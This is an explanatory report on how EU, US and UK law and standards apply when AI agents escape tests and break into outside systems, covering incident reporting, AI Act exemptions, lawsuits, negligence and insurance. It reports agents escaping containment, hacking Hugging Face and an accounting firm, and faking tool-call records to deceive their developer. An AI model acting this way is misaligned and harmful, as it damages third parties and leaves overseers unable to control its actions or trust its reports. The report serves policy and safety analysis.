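In all three places the victim has a clearer duty to report than the developer whose agent broke in. European and British data protection law generally gives the accounting firm 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data, and every US state has its own law on notifying people whose data has leaked.

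### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for models and for the systems people build from them. All providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", which include loss of control and cyber offence.

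The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can add other models, and it explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs in the group. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

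A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

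These deadlines work better for a theft of tax records than for misbehaviour that hurts nobody. The code allows 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm when they filled the dormant wiki with messages, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. OpenAI filed no report about an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required one.

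Reporting duties also depend on the developer noticing, and OpenAI at first didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Why most agents fall outside the high-risk list

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those classed as "high-risk". Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet cybersecurity requirements. An agent's provider has these duties only if the agent qualifies as high-risk. That depends mainly on whether the agent's purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure.

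The Act's model rules apply to the model inside an agent, and its transparency rules apply to agents that talk to people. Otherwise, the Act leaves out most office agents. The accounting firm's agent fixes invoices, which isn't a listed high-risk purpose, so the Act doesn't require anyone to test it against hostile emails. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would be high-risk. The list classifies agents by purpose, but the damage a hijacker can do depends on what the agent can access. An agent with an administrator's password and an unlisted purpose can therefore be more dangerous than a high-risk agent and be subject to fewer requirements.

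An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties were postponed because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

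The amendment also divides supervision. The AI Office generally supervises agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, whose maker also developed the model, while national authorities supervise most agents that one company builds on another company's model. A flaw that lies partly in the model and partly in the tools around it may need two investigations.

### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

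The developer in the example may have had no duties under the AI Act, depending on whether either of two exemptions in Article 2 applies. The first, in the text hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers models that a provider develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second covers research, testing and development before anyone places the model on the market or puts it into service.

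Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which imposes duties when something is put on the market or into use. The argument against coverage is that an unreleased model under test has reached neither stage. OpenAI has pointed out that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

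The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties of advanced providers apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have also suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The offence would then be the poor assessment inside the company, and the break-in would be evidence of it.

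A third reading depends on how the developer uses its model internally. In the legal memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. So once a developer's European staff use an unreleased agent to write code, the Act may apply to the model as if the company had sold it.

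Pistillo also reads the scientific exemption narrowly, arguing that a model intended as the basis for commercial products doesn't have science as its "sole" purpose. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which exempts scientific research done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. Running tens of thousands of agents on a network they can get out of would be hard to describe as a controlled, laboratory-scale experiment.

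But Pistillo accepts that testing before any internal use probably falls outside the Act. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from that exemption. A developer that deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, as AISI did in Britain, would have trouble claiming the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they meant their tests to be simulations.

The answer may therefore differ between models in the same incident. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and the Act applies much more clearly to that model than to the research model that the other agents used. Under the narrow reading, a developer would have the fewest duties when it runs its newest models with their filters off.

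### The EU inquiries as of 6 December

The AI Office can now request information and access to a model, require changes that reduce risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a second resort if technical talks with the provider don't suffice. Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

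The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Its requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

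The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could start in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Headlines about the EU "investigating" the two companies describe this earlier stage. The outcome matters to other developers too, because Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test.

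Some of the AI Office's powers would do little in the example. The office can't recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, notes that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify other measures they may require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. The right to examine a model is also less useful once the developer has deactivated it, as METR found at OpenAI.

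Staffing also limits enforcement. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Agence Europe's broader count is 40 people working on safety, out of the AI Office's 140 staff. METR's investigators needed AI to read the transcripts from a single incident.

### Federal action in the United States

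No federal statute required the Californian developer to assess its agent before the test. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

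The export order shows how broadly an old law can be applied. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. But outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the testing framework, The Information reported. The framework also concerns release, so it would not cover an agent that escapes months earlier or a research model that the developer never intends to sell.

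Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that all three would leave stronger state laws in place. They would treat the break-in at the accounting firm differently:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the developer would face evaluations but no fixed rule on containment.
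- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which comes too late for an escape during testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It fits the example best, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

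A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed OpenAI's disclosure in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That power would have helped little in the first week of the Hugging Face attack, because nobody in government or at OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

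### State laws and the suits against developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing these risks than any federal law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, as Pistillo notes, assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. SB 53 states the duty on internal use explicitly, while lawyers are trying to interpret the EU's law as including one.

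The theft of the tax records would probably still fall outside the law's reporting rule. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds of incident it defines involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked records of their tool calls during a test of something else. A prosecutor could argue that this qualifies, and OpenAI could answer that the fakes were small experiments.

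New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Companies must report faster in New York than in California, but they still have to decide whether a break-in without casualties counts. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, and New York's can seek more for repeat violations. Both amounts are small compared with these companies' revenue.

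California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Four days earlier, non-profit groups including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws on unfair business practices, Claims Journal reports. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. No court has yet tested the allegations in either case. California's case may be the more useful precedent, because it concerns a particular event and what a careful developer would have foreseen.

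### The United Kingdom's reliance on older laws

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. AISI tests leading models by agreement with their developers and can't compel access to them. If the accounting firm were in London, the police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the data protection regulator could examine how the leak happened. The regulator might well investigate the firm first, even though it was the victim, because it was responsible for its clients' records.

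The 1990 law fits a human intruder. Its basic offence requires a person to cause a computer to do something, intending to gain access and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The developer's staff started the agent, but they meant it to attack a test network. Recklessly damaging a computer can also be an offence, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

AISI's July test would have raised the same difficulty if the agents had caused harm, because nobody had asked them to send malicious code to strangers.

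After several such incidents, the NCSC published guidance on agents in August. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, it recommends sandboxes for riskier uses, network access that is blocked by default, a separate identity and short-lived credentials for each agent, and a way to stop an agent immediately. A developer that followed all of this guidance would have been much less likely to lose control of a test, but no British law requires developers to follow it.

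### What guidance and standards ask for

Much of the detailed advice on agents comes from documents that nobody enforces.

| Document | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies in five countries | Narrow permissions, and agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | The organisation itself |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Common ways to identify agents and authorise their actions | Nobody yet, as the work is under way |
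| OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* | Protection against ten threats, including hijacked goals, tool misuse and poisoned memory | The organisation, or an auditor it hires |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessment, security and incident reports for advanced models | The AI Office |

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter than most organisations' practice. It would rule out the accounting firm's original agent, which could read clients' emails and held a company credential. It also calls for software to check an agent's permissions each time the agent acts, because an approval given at start-up may later be out of date. It suggests first asking whether the organisation needs the task at all, since dropping a pointless process is safer than automating it. The agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

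In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative that focuses on verifying agents' identities, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. Verified identities would have helped the accounting firm find out whose agent had broken in, but they would not have kept the agent out, because an intruder using a stolen password has no reason to present its own credentials.

OWASP's list names threats and suggests defences. The last item, "rogue agents", comes closest to describing an unintended attack. OWASP doesn't certify anyone, so a customer can't tell whether a builder who claims to follow the list has read it once or spent months testing.

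The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, sets out ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity, interruptibility and stability when several agents work together. It reports that practice is much further along for some principles than for others, and that groups of agents are among the least settled subjects. A mandatory standard written now would therefore be fairly reliable on permissions, but its rules on how large groups of agents behave together would be mostly guesswork.

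Voluntary guidance can still have legal force. A customer can write it into a contract, and a judge can treat widely accepted advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. If the accounting firm gave an agent its tax records after cybersecurity agencies in five countries warned against using agents for sensitive work, the firm's clients would have a good argument that it was careless.

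### Proving intent and foreseeability

Computer-crime law works well against people who misuse agents. The criminals who ran ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions intended to break in, and using an agent to do it doesn't change that. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and EU law also requires intent.

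In an unintended attack, there may be no person who had the required intent, and the law doesn't treat an AI agent as someone who can commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show what the staff knew. A manager who watched an agent attack a real company and let it continue would have a weak defense. OpenAI staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal package store, but that is quite different from knowing that the agents would attack Hugging Face in July.

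Negligence requires no intent. The accounting firm would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a loss that was foreseeable in kind. The American judge Learned Hand put the question of precautions into a formula in 1947. Leaving one out is careless if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

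*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose checking a test network for open connections costs $20,000, and an escape would cause $5 million of damage. If the chance of an escape without the check is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the developer should have paid for the check. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5,000, and skipping the check looks reasonable. The case therefore depends on the chance of an escape, and most of the evidence about that is in the developer's files.

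The events of 2026 have made a low estimate harder to defend. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that launched 100,000 similar runs could expect about two incidents. The rate may be too high for a well-run laboratory, because the tests had particular mistakes in their set-up, but it is still enough to show that a developer should have considered the possibility.

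The victim may prove carelessness and still recover little. In negligence cases, courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The accounting firm's main losses, investigators' fees and lost clients, would be of this kind.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, so the accounting firm could not use it. Gori also raises the defence that a product left its maker's control against the maker's will. If a court accepted that defence for an escaped agent, the developer would benefit from the failure that caused the harm, unless the court also examined what the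 developer had done to prevent the escape.

If the accounting firm's own agent causes the harm instead, the firm has a contract with the agent's builder, and that contract probably caps what the builder must pay. The firm's clients never agreed to that cap, but they would usually sue the firm, which may have to cover whatever it owes them above the cap. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the ExploitGym test, so a cap in OpenAI's customer terms would be unlikely to limit Hugging Face's claim.

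### What insurance can add

A cyber insurance policy usually pays for investigating a break-in and notifying clients, whether the intruder was a person or a program. The accounting firm might therefore recover its costs from its insurer within months. The insurer, which has far more money for lawyers than the firm, could then try to recover what it paid from the developer.

Cyber insurance policies often exclude state-backed attacks. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude serious ones since 2023. An insurer relying on this exclusion has to show who was behind the attack, which is getting harder as lone criminals run campaigns that once needed a state's resources.

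Insurers could also check security measures that governments don't. An insurer that charged less for agents with narrow permissions and separate logs would have a reason to check for both, much as a fire insurer asks about sprinklers. But to set premiums, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, and the available records aren't enough to calculate that rate.

Shared models cause a second difficulty. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an agent, and the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year. It will rarely see more than 130, so it needs roughly $13 million to cover them. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw would expose them all, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Since nearly all the widely used agents run on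 three companies' models, insurers have good reason to limit this cover or exclude it.

### The case for rules written for agents

Supporters of new rules can point to specific gaps. There may be no duty to assess or report an AI system's escape during testing, and there is no clear deadline for reporting a warning sign that caused no harm. A powerful office agent needs no security test if its purpose is unlisted. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that existing security frameworks assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in order. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each, which makes it hard to tell who did what when something goes wrong.

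Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't help enough unless companies have stronger incentives to use them. A developer bears the whole cost of a slower, better-contained test, while people outside the company suffer much of the damage if an agent escapes. Lawsuits could correct this, but only if victims can find out whose agent attacked them, prove carelessness and recover more than a fraction of their losses.

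### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents reply that breaking into computers is already illegal and that people can already be held liable for carelessness. These laws don't mention agents, so they won't go out of date when agents change. The European Commission has resisted calls for new safeguards, telling reporters in September that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but argues that the AI Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

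They can also cite the Digital Omnibus, since the EU passed detailed rules before the standards existed and then had to delay the rules. A rule written in 2024 that required approval for each action might now forbid useful monitoring agents that need to react in seconds.

The most serious objection to requiring prior approval for every agent that scans a network is that it would burden defenders. Security teams use agents to sort alerts, investigate phishing and find flaws. The accounting firm's security provider would have to comply, while a criminal running ARTEX on an open model would ignore the rule. The blocked responders at Hugging Face show that a sensible restriction can hinder defenders when they most need to act.

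This objection is strong against licences for agents in general but much weaker against rules for dangerous tests. A duty to check the routes out of a test network, keep logs that agents can't reach and report any break-in within days would fall on a few large developers and would not slow a hospital's security team or the maintainer of a small open-source project. OpenAI has already adopted stricter containment and a rule for pausing tests after severe alerts, so the burden can't be prohibitive.

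Existing law works best for misuse, where a person intended the crime and the main problem is catching them. It works less well for hijacked agents, because the attacker is often out of reach and the dispute becomes one over contracts between the victim, the builder and the model's developer. The gap is widest for attacks that nobody intended. A short law on testing and reporting could close much of that gap without defining an agent, and California's rule on internal use shows that legislators can write such a law. A court ruling against OpenAI might achieve part of the same result, but it would come years after the break-in and bind only one state's courts.
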